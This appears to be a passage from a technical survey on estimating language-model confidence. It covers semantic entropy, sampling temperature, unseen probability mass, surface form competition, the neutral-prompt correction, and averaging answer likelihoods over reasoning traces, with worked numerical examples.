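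Their main similarity measure was the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) also recommends measures that treat responses as sets of tokens. But for short factual answers, word overlap can be a poor guide to whether two responses agree. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of five words and score 0.60, while "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra" share one of four and score only 0.25.

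### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group responses by meaning, counting two as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. The question is necessary because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

A smaller language model, trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, checks both directions. The program compares each new response with one member of each existing group. If it finds no match, the response starts a new group. The semantic entropy is then the entropy over groups:

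SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the total probability of all strings with meaning c. In an example from the paper, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. The first two answers have the same meaning, so grouping them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Two methods estimate P(c | x) from samples. The standard version adds up the likelihoods of the sampled strings in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. The discrete version uses each group's share of the samples and needs no access to probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that the two performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared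 with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer.

Simply counting the distinct meanings among sampled answers helps predict whether the model is right. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question and found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

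The method is meant to catch errors that vary from sample to sample. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. Like the likelihood-based measures, the method misses falsehoods that the model has firmly learned and repeats in every sample.

Semantic entropy also scores the question as a whole, not each answer. If nine sampled answers are Canberra and one is Sydney, both answers get the same semantic entropy, although their agreement rates are 0.9 and 0.1.

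### How temperature and truncation change the target

More samples bring the agreement rate closer to a probability that depends on the sampler. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) explicitly defines the majority answer's share at a particular temperature. At a temperature of zero, all samples agree, however uncertain the model is.

Many samplers also truncate the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, removes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. The table shows the effect on three one-token answers.

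| Sampler | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| T = 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| T = 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |

At T = 0.7, the agreement rate for A approaches 0.81, so even a million samples won't give an estimate of 0.70. With top-p truncation, C never appears, however many samples are drawn, and the 3/n rule applies only to its probability under the truncated distribution. These settings are common. Lyu and colleagues sampled at T = 0.4, and Farquhar and colleagues sampled at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50.

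If the likelihoods are available, reweighting can undo the effect of temperature for one-token answers. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T, so weighting each sampled answer y by p(y)^(1 − 1/T) restores the original proportions. For longer answers, this is only approximate, because the sampler rescales the probabilities separately at each token. Reweighting also cannot recover answers that truncation has removed.

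Sampling settings affect accuracy as well as confidence. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on three datasets and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% with temperature and up to 8% with top-p. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that higher temperatures make single samples less accurate but improve the majority answer once there are enough samples. The best results were often near a temperature of 1.

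The best temperature for voting may not be the best for detecting errors. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at T = 0.5, which balanced the variety of the samples against their accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues, using newer, instruction-tuned models, reported that details of the sampling scheme made little difference. Some researchers tune the temperature on labelled questions. Xiao and colleagues instead mixed six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. This widened the difference in similarity between correct and incorrect responses, but an average over the mixture does not estimate the answer's probability at any single temperature.

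### The probability of answers not sampled

A sample usually leaves out some possible outputs. This biases the estimated entropy, but not the agreement rate of an answer chosen in advance. The discrete entropy of ten samples can't exceed log 10, or 2.30, even if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of meanings.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this bias for five models on four question-answering datasets. They compared the discrete entropy of ten samples with a likelihood-based entropy from 100 samples, which they treated as the true value. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average.

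Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability, or missing mass, is the number of groups that contain exactly one answer, divided by the number of answers sampled. If ten answers form groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/10, or 0.2. Dividing the four observed groups by the remaining 0.8 gives an estimate of about five meanings in total. The method fails at the extremes. For example, if all ten answers differ in meaning, it assigns all the probability to unseen meanings.

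McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with one based on how strongly the responses entail each other. Their correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For one Mistral model on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) uses a related correction and reports that it helped most with the fewest samples.

A more accurate entropy estimate isn't necessarily better for detecting errors. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) developed another entropy estimator for small samples. It had the lowest average error of the methods they compared in simulations with more possible answers than samples, but a specialised variant came third at detecting incorrect model answers.

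When likelihoods are available, they can be used to calculate the probability of the answers that weren't sampled. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, add up the likelihoods of the distinct sampled strings and subtract the total from 1. Each string must include an end marker so that the probabilities don't overlap. In their example, the complete answers "vatican" and "vatican city" have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for everything else.

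They used this remainder as an uncertainty score for Falcon-40B-Instruct on 500 trivia questions. Its AUROC was similar to that of ordinary entropy over strings, and stayed about the same even with a single sample. In that case the remainder is 1 minus the likelihood of the sampled answer, which closely resembles the measure that Aichberger and colleagues derived for the most probable output. A version with length-normalised likelihoods and no end marker performed worst, and got worse with more samples.

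The remainder does not measure disagreement among the sampled answers. If a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" with probability 0.5 each and the sample contains both, the remainder is zero. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore propose adding it to entropy-based measures.

### Replacing random samples with beam search

Random sampling often repeats short answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from a Gemma model with four billion parameters. About 30–50% of the samples were duplicates when answers had two to four tokens, compared with about 17% for eight tokens or more. Duplicates are useful when counting answers because they show which ones are more probable, but they add no information if the program can read the likelihoods.

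Fadeeva and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps the M most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with M different answers. The model therefore generates its own list of candidates. The confidence in an answer is its average similarity to all the answers on the list, weighted by their candidate-normalised likelihoods.

Suppose beam search finds "Canberra" with probability 0.50, "It's Canberra" with 0.20 and "Sydney" with 0.10. Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so the confidence in Canberra is 0.875. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how much of the remaining 0.20 belongs to other answers that mean Canberra. Repeating the search gives the same result, so the estimate has no random error, but repetition can't reduce its bias.

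Beam search with ten candidates is not guaranteed to be more accurate than sampling when its list covers more than 84.2% of the probability, although Fadeeva and colleagues state that it is. Their proof uses the largest possible sampling variance, but a guarantee would need the smallest. Suppose the list covers 85%, everything on it matches the answer, and nothing outside it does. Beam search then gives a confidence of 1.00 instead of 0.85, an error of 0.15, while the standard error of ten random samples is 0.11. In their trivia data, 22.7% of questions met the 84.2% condition.

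The experimental results are better evidence for the method. The researchers tested six models on six datasets and scored each method by how much accuracy improved when the system rejected its least confident answers. On this scale, random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. When confidence was measured by similarity to the chosen answer, beam search raised the average score for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046. The error margins were often as large as the gains, so the consistent improvement across models is more convincing than any single gain.

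The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where samples repeat less often. Whether the score took the chosen answer into account mattered more than the sampling method. For the pretrained Gemma model, similarity to the chosen answer scored 0.630 with ordinary sampling, while semantic entropy, which ignores which answer the model chose, scored 0.401.

### Where grouping breaks down

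The entailment model can make mistakes that put equivalent answers in separate groups or different answers in the same group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 responses by hand and found that their model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on conversational ones. Errors can accumulate because grouping ten equivalent answers takes nine comparisons. If each comparison were correct 92.7% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would be correct only about half the time.

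Answers that differ only in detail can be counted as disagreement even if the entailment model makes no mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know.

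Two long answers may agree on some claims and differ on others. Two sampled biographies of the same person may also cover different topics, such as family and career, without disagreeing about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions it might answer, then gave three new short answers to each question. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

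This procedure takes 18 new answers per claim. Some of the generated questions missed the obvious point of a claim, and the researchers identify question generation as the main source of errors. Repeated refusals such as "unknown" would agree with each other and be mistaken for confidence, so the program set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained such a phrase.

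For the biographies, they also loosened the test for equivalence, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This test matches "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it can make the groups depend on the order of the samples. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" both match it and join the same group. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" contradicts it and starts a new group.

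## One answer in many wordings

An answer likelihood belongs to one string, but a question usually asks for a fact that several strings can express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the example of the Empire State Building, whose location is equally "NYC" and "New York City". To get the probability that a model gives a certain answer, however it words it, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this with a function B that maps every output string z to an answer:

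P(answer k | x) = Σ P(z | x), over all strings z with B(z) = k

They use a second language model as B to reduce each output to a short standard answer, whereas semantic entropy groups outputs by entailment. With either method, the agreement rate at temperature 1 estimates the whole sum, while the answer likelihood is one term of it.

Suppose the question is "What is the most populous nation in North America?" and a model gives these probabilities to complete replies, including the end marker. (The figures are invented.)

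| Reply | Likelihood | Answer | Total for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22 | the US | 0.60 |
| USA | 0.20 | the US | 0.60 |
| America | 0.18 | the US | 0.60 |
| Canada | 0.30 | Canada | 0.30 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | other | 0.10 |

The most probable string is "Canada", but the most probable answer is the US, which is correct. Of twenty samples at a temperature of 1, about twelve would name the US and six Canada. As the number of samples grows, the agreement rate for the US approaches 0.60, while the likelihood of "United States" stays at 0.22. Even when the most probable string is the right answer, its likelihood understates how often the model gives that answer, which is why Torrielli and colleagues expected their single-string score to be too low.

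### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They report that GPT-3 scored "USA" higher than "Canada" on the question above, but scored "Canada" higher once they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A." In another of their examples, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. Ranking by likelihood therefore puts answers with many common paraphrases at a disadvantage.

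Generic strings such as "I don't know" also take up probability. Torrielli and colleagues saw this when they asked for a hidden word and the model gave probability to the word "secret" itself. This lowers the likelihood of every candidate, so raw likelihood understates the model's confidence, but it need not change which candidate comes first. Synonyms distort the ranking more because they usually take probability from only one candidate.

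Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can change the choice. Let M be the summed likelihood of the listed options, none of which is the beginning of another. All the unlisted wordings together have at most 1 − M. Even if every one of them meant the same as the second-placed option, that option could not overtake the first when:

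1 − M < P(first option | x) − P(second option | x)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so the choice is safe. If the list in the earlier example contains only "United States" and "Canada", the remainder of 0.48 is larger than the gap of 0.08, so the choice could be wrong, and in this example it is. The test uses only numbers the program has already computed. It is conservative because much of the remainder may be unrelated to either option.

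### The neutral-prompt correction

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. It scores the answer twice, once after the question and once after a neutral prompt that suggests the type of answer without asking anything:

corrected score = log P(a | question) − log P(a | neutral prompt)

For a question that starts "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is "because". Biderman and colleagues list the empty string and "Answer:" as other choices. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of an answer with no context varied wildly, so they preferred a short prompt from the same domain.

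Suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after "Answer:", while "Canada" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01. The question makes "U.S. of A." 200 times as probable and "Canada" 30 times as probable, so "U.S. of A." gets the higher corrected score, even though "Canada" is 150 times as probable after the question. Unusual wording lowers an answer's probability after both prompts, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels much of this penalty.

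This ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. It can be 200, so it isn't a probability and can't be read as the chance that the answer is right. An answer that goes from one in a billion to one in a million scores higher than one that goes from 0.2 to 0.8. Turning the ratios into a probability distribution would require adding them up over every possible string. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that this would take far too much computation and would be unreliable, because models estimate very small probabilities badly.

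The correction also gives artificially low scores to answers that fit many questions, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out. By Bayes' rule, P(a | x) / P(a) equals P(x | a) / P(x). P(x) is the same for every option, so the correction ranks the options by P(x | a), the probability of the question given the answer. "Water" is the answer to a great many questions, and the probability given "water" is spread over all of them, so each one is improbable.

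One can still normalise the ratios over a short list, which would give "U.S. of A." 200/230, or 0.87. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) restates a derivation showing that this figure is the probability of picking out the true answer from among distractors drawn at random from the neutral distribution. The wrong options in a real test are rarely random, because test writers choose them to be tempting.

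### How well the correction works

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 multiple-choice test sets, without solved examples in the prompt. For each of eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the correction had the best or joint-best accuracy on more test sets than any other rule. For the largest GPT-3 model, it was best or joint best on 10 of the 16. These are some of that model's accuracies, in per cent.

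| Test | Likelihood | Length-normalised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 63.6 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction fails in the last two rows, and the researchers suggest a reason for each. In ARC-Easy, the right option is often a stock phrase that is probable even without the question, and the correction removes that advantage. In HellaSwag, the wrong options tend to be strange sentences even out of context, and dividing by the neutral probability removes the penalty for that strangeness.

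It is less clear that the gains come from undoing surface form competition. Every SST-2 question has the same two labels, so the correction subtracts the same two constants each time. Subtracting them can remove a consistent preference for one label, whether or not that label has synonyms.

Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by reversing COPA. They put each option first and scored the same sentence after it, so that no two wordings competed. Their results only weakly support their conclusion that competition was the main reason plain likelihood did poorly. Reversal raised the accuracy of plain likelihood for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The largest model got 83.6% on the reversed questions, compared with 85.2% on the originals and 89.2% with the correction. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the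 benefit.

Niu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering*, tested whether scores hold up when the wording changes. A program replaced words in the correct option with synonyms, searching for a version that would make the model choose a wrong option. On COPA, the accuracy of length-normalised likelihood fell from 73.6% to 4.6%. The accuracy of a score closely related to the correction, also length-normalised, fell from 74.6% to 16.2%. The program was searching for the worst case, and some of its synonyms may have changed the meaning, but accuracy would have fallen less if the score had cancelled the effect of wording.

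In later results, the correction's effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice tests. The correction always raised accuracy when the prompt did not show the options. But the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, started from poor accuracy without the options, and when the prompt showed them, the correction usually lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the GPT-3 team found a similar correction helpful on only 5 of 17 datasets.

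Those models are now old, but newer tests show a similar dependence on the model. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of tracking a model's progress during pretraining. One criterion was how far scores rise above chance, relative to their noise. When set-ups differed only in normalisation, the correction won 66% of comparisons on this criterion for models with two billion parameters, but 17% for three models with seven to nine billion. Another criterion was how steadily scores improve over training, and on this the correction did worst for the small models, winning 18% of comparisons. These criteria measure how useful a benchmark is to developers and do not directly measure calibration.

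Many evaluators choose a rule for each dataset. For example, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the correction to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides by character count on five other tests. The choice of rule can change which option is selected. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules, including the correction, picked the same option only 58% to 63% of the time.

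### Adding up the wordings

The most direct remedy is to score several wordings of each candidate and add up their likelihoods. In the North American example, adding the likelihoods of "United States", "USA" and "America" recovers the full 0.60. This method requires a list of aliases, each scored with an end marker.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, produced aliases by translating each candidate into German and back. They kept five versions of each candidate, added up their likelihoods and divided by the total for all candidates. With a question-answering model of three billion parameters, this lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder one. Temperature scaling did better on both, with ECEs of 0.049 and 0.075. On questions whose answers are phrases from a passage, the aliases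 left the ECE at 0.114.

The gains may be small because the multiple-choice prompts already listed the options, which leaves less probability for other wordings. Automatic aliases are also imperfect. For "devoted", as a description of a person, the translation system produced "dedicated", which fits the question, and "commitment", which doesn't. A missing alias makes the total too low, and an alias with a different meaning makes it too high. Comparing two candidates is also unfair if one has a fuller list of aliases.

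Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, assigns every string either to one of the declared answers or to an "unexpressed" remainder. In a medical illustration, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, so the total for urgent care is 0.60. A reworded prompt might change the two figures to 0.20 and 0.40 without changing the total. Dixon also warns that many commercial services return only the few most probable tokens at each position. The probability of a wording that doesn't appear there is unknown, and recording it as zero underestimates the total.

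For one-word answers, adding up the probabilities of a few spellings may be enough. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) does this for four forms of each word, much as Phalod did for "True", but uses only the first token of each form. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", the total for "Canberra" would include every reply that starts with the token "Can".

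Niu and colleagues avoid the alias list by sampling. They draw 500 answers from GPT-2 without showing it the options, and let each sample vote for every option with a weight that depends on how similar the two are in meaning:

weight = exp[(similarity − 1) / 0.1]

This method is in effect an agreement rate that counts partial matches. An identical meaning counts as 1, a similarity of 0.9 as 0.37 and a similarity of 0.5 as less than 0.01. Under the same synonym attack on COPA, its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.0%, but it kept far more of its accuracy than either likelihood-based score. It still needs the extra compute that sampling requires, and its results depend on how a second model scores similarity.

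### Showing the options and scoring letters

Listing the possible answers in the prompt also makes the model less likely to use other wordings. The program can then score either the full text of each option or its letter label, A to D. Letters are usually single tokens, so scoring them removes differences in length and wording.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, with lettered options and one solved example, all six models put nearly all of the probability on the letters. When models trained to follow instructions were given two examples, competition between wordings could have changed their choice in at most 5% of questions.

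Accuracy did not always rise with the total probability of the options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did well only when the prompt listed the options, while GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, trained only to predict the next token, did best without the list. The researchers also tried prompts with the options but no question. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the list alone raised the average total probability of the options from 0% to 67%. Accuracy stayed between 24% and 30% with or without the list, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A high total therefore shows that the model is following the answer format, even if it picks the right answer no more often than chance.

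Scoring answer letters requires a model that can connect each letter to its text, and small models often can't. Letter scoring won 20% of Qian and colleagues' comparisons for the two-billion-parameter models and 38% for the larger ones. Scoring the answer texts without listing the options in the prompt won 76% and 61%. A compromise, which lists the options without letters and scores their texts, did best for the larger models in Norwegian.

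Using letters also introduces letter bias, a preference for a particular letter or position regardless of the text beside it. If a model tends to pick A, an answer gets a higher confidence score just for being listed first. Averaging over different orders of the options reduces this bias but requires a separate pass for each order.

The letter's probability can also be read in two ways, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both. Suppose B has probability 0.30, the other letters have 0.05 in total, and words that would start a sentence, such as "The", have 0.65. The raw confidence in B is 0.30, but B's share of the probability on letters is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. The raw figure is too low if the model would have answered B in those sentences. The share assumes that the answers in those sentences would be split among the options in the same proportions as the letters.

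### Dividing by a list of candidates

Candidate normalisation solves part of the problem by removing the probability taken by generic strings. Torrielli and colleagues credit this for their good results from scoring a known list of words. But normalisation does not combine the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. With "United States" and "Canada" as the only candidates, Canada's score rises from 0.30 to 0.58, which makes the wrong choice look more certain. Adding the probabilities of each country's aliases before normalising gives the United States 0.67 and Canada 0.33.

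The list may also lack the right answer. Woodrow and Piech show that using a closed list overestimates a candidate's probability whenever answers outside the list have any probability. They therefore include an "other" category when they ask a model to state probabilities. The equivalent for likelihoods is to report the remainder, 1 − M, alongside the normalised scores.

A list of candidate answers sampled from the model may be incomplete. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models. On average, the reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, so they added it by hand. All the sampled answers were wrong for only 56% of the questions, which suggests that the model sometimes gave a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

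### When wording stops mattering

If every answer has only one likely form, the sum over wordings has only one important term. Nakkiran and colleagues treat true/false questions and option letters as the easy case because a single token contains the whole response. Yes/no questions are similar once the program has added up the probabilities of variants in spacing and capitals. Longer answers in a strict format, such as a four-digit year or a code from a fixed list, can also have one likely form if the model keeps to the format. A quick way to test this is to check that M is close to 1.

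The neutral-prompt correction then has little competition among wordings to undo, and it can reduce accuracy. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, it lowered the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 58.5% to 53.5%.

When a model immediately gives a one-token answer, the answer likelihood and the agreement rate at temperature 1 estimate the same quantity, apart from sampling error. This is no longer true if the model writes out its reasoning first, even when the final answer is a single letter.

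## Answers that follow written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, each sample contains its own reasoning trace, and the trace largely determines the final answer. The probability that the model ends at an answer a is therefore an average over all the traces it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z), over all traces z

Here, P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z after question x, and P(a | x, z) is the probability of answer a once the trace is in the context. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) calls this sum the answer marginal. If an answer has several wordings, the sum includes all of them.

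In sampling, the model draws a trace and then an answer given that trace, as in the formula, so the agreement rate at a temperature of 1 estimates the answer marginal. Teacher forcing needs a fixed text before the answer, and neither of the two obvious choices of text gives the answer marginal.

One option is to score the answer immediately after the question, before any reasoning. In an invented example, a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and 95% of its reasoning traces end at the correct answer, 408. The model almost never starts its reply with "408", so the likelihood of the answer in that position is close to zero. Adding "The answer is" to the prompt might raise the likelihood to 0.15, but this is the probability that the model gives 408 without doing any working.

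The other choice is to score the answer after one sampled trace. If the trace ends with "340 + 68 = 408", the likelihood of 408 will be close to 1, but if it contains a mistake and ends with 418, the likelihood of 418 will be close to 1 instead. The score therefore mostly measures whether the answer agrees with that trace, and it gives little information about what answers other traces would reach.

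### Saturation after a single trace

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) measured how extreme these scores get in mathematics. It tested five models with three to eight billion parameters on word problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. Each model wrote its reasoning and then a number, and one of the confidence scores was the average probability of the tokens in that number. The table gives the results on GSMHard.

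| Model | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | Implied mean confidence | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.98 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.96 | 0.588 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.97 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.701 | 0.298 | 1.00 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.810 | 0.190 | 1.00 | 0.144 |

The implied mean confidence is the accuracy plus the ECE, which is correct if confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE equals the error rate to three decimal places on all three datasets, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, which appears to be the ICML 2026 version of the same study, also describes individual token probabilities as highly saturated.

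The last column of the table averages the token probabilities over the whole response, including the trace. This lowered the ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Part of the improvement may only reflect lower scores, since lowering every value of an overconfident score improves its ECE. But the traces also contained some information about whether the answer was right. When Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it tended to rise in responses that reached the right answer and fall in those that reached a wrong one.

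Recalibration can make saturated scores look well calibrated, but it doesn't fix the saturation. Isotonic regression cut the answer-token ECE of Qwen3-8B on GSMHard from 0.190 to 0.034. But if nearly all the raw scores are 1, the recalibrated scores are nearly constant too, so they still can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Answer probabilities do not always saturate after reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities of answer letters on four multiple-choice tests. After reasoning, the probabilities concentrated on one letter for the gpt-oss and Magistral models, which tended to commit to an option early in the trace. They stayed spread out for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, which compared several options in their traces. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results in mathematics. The type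 of question could explain the difference, because a calculation usually ends with a number that the model only has to copy, while a discussion of four options can end without a choice.

Ma and colleagues also tried to recover some uncertainty without generating new traces. They kept the trace fixed, turned on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and measured how much the answer tokens' distributions varied between passes. This reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard to 0.152. The method takes about five passes and requires choosing a dropout rate for each model and dataset. As the researchers acknowledge, it cannot capture the uncertainty that comes from other possible traces.

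### Averaging the likelihood over traces

Sampling and teacher forcing can be combined to estimate the answer marginal directly:

1. Sample n traces at a temperature of 1, stopping each one before it states its answer.
2. Append the same fixed answer a to every trace and compute its likelihood by teacher forcing. Call the results q₁ to qₙ.
3. Average them: (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n.

Each qᵢ is P(a | x, zᵢ) for a trace drawn with probability P(z | x), so its expected value is the sum at the start of this section. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as is the agreement rate. If the sampler uses a lower temperature for the traces, both estimate a different average, even if the answer likelihood comes from the unmodified probabilities.

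The difference between the two estimates is in the noise. Voting replaces each qᵢ with a random draw that is 1 with probability qᵢ and 0 otherwise. The variance of a single vote therefore has two parts:

variance of a vote = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The first part of the variance comes from differences between traces. The second part comes from sampling an answer after each trace, and scoring the answer by teacher forcing instead of sampling it removes this part. This is called Rao-Blackwellisation. It replaces a random quantity with its expected value given what is already known, which never increases the variance.

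Suppose a model can write four equally likely traces, and the likelihood q of the fixed answer after each is 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.97. The mean of q is 0.75. If the model gives this answer after every trace except the third, the vote share is also 0.75. The variance of one vote is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The mean of q² is 0.7035, so the variance of q is 0.7035 − 0.75² = 0.141. The rest of the vote's variance is the average of q(1 − q), which is 0.047. Averaging q over 30 traces therefore gives about as precise an estimate as averaging 40 votes.

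The saving depends on how undecided the model still is at the end of each trace.

| Likelihoods after four traces | Mean | Variance of one vote | Variance of one likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.10, 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.141 |
| 0.999, 0.999, 0.003, 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.186 |

In the top row, the trace makes no difference, so one likelihood gives the answer's exact marginal probability. In the bottom row, each likelihood is nearly 0 or 1, almost the same as a vote, so scoring the answers saves less than 1% of the samples. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that modern models doing mathematics are usually close to the bottom row.

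The program should average the likelihoods, not their logarithms. For the four traces in the middle row, the average log-likelihood is −0.60, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.75, because the one low likelihood sharply lowers the average of the logarithms. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, therefore average the probabilities over as many as 32 traces before taking the logarithm. This still underestimates the true log-probability on average, but the error shrinks with more traces.

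Averaging over sampled traces is also less reliable for rare answers than teacher forcing is without reasoning. Suppose one trace in a thousand leads to an answer with near certainty, and the answer has a likelihood of one in a million after every other trace. The answer's marginal probability is then about 0.001. A sample of twenty traces will include none that lead to the answer 98% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0.000001. The likelihood after each trace is exact, but the traces are a random sample, so the estimate can be far too low for an answer that depends on an unusual line of reasoning.

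### Where to stop the trace

Averaging reduces the noise only if the trace stops before the answer is determined. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trace that ends by stating a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. After that sentence, the likelihood of 7 will be close to 1 and the likelihood of 6 close to 0. This does not bias the average, because the model would answer 7 after this trace. But scoring the likelihood then gives no more information than counting the sampled answer as a vote.

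Cutting the trace earlier leaves the answer undecided but changes what the likelihood measures. The estimate needs the probability that the model *eventually* answers 6 from that point. If the program cuts the trace halfway and adds "The answer is 6", the likelihood measures how probable that answer is if the model has to stop reasoning there. The program could instead cut just before "7 apples" and score 6 as the next word, but it would have to find that place in free text. Choosing the cut by looking at the words that follow it can also introduce bias.

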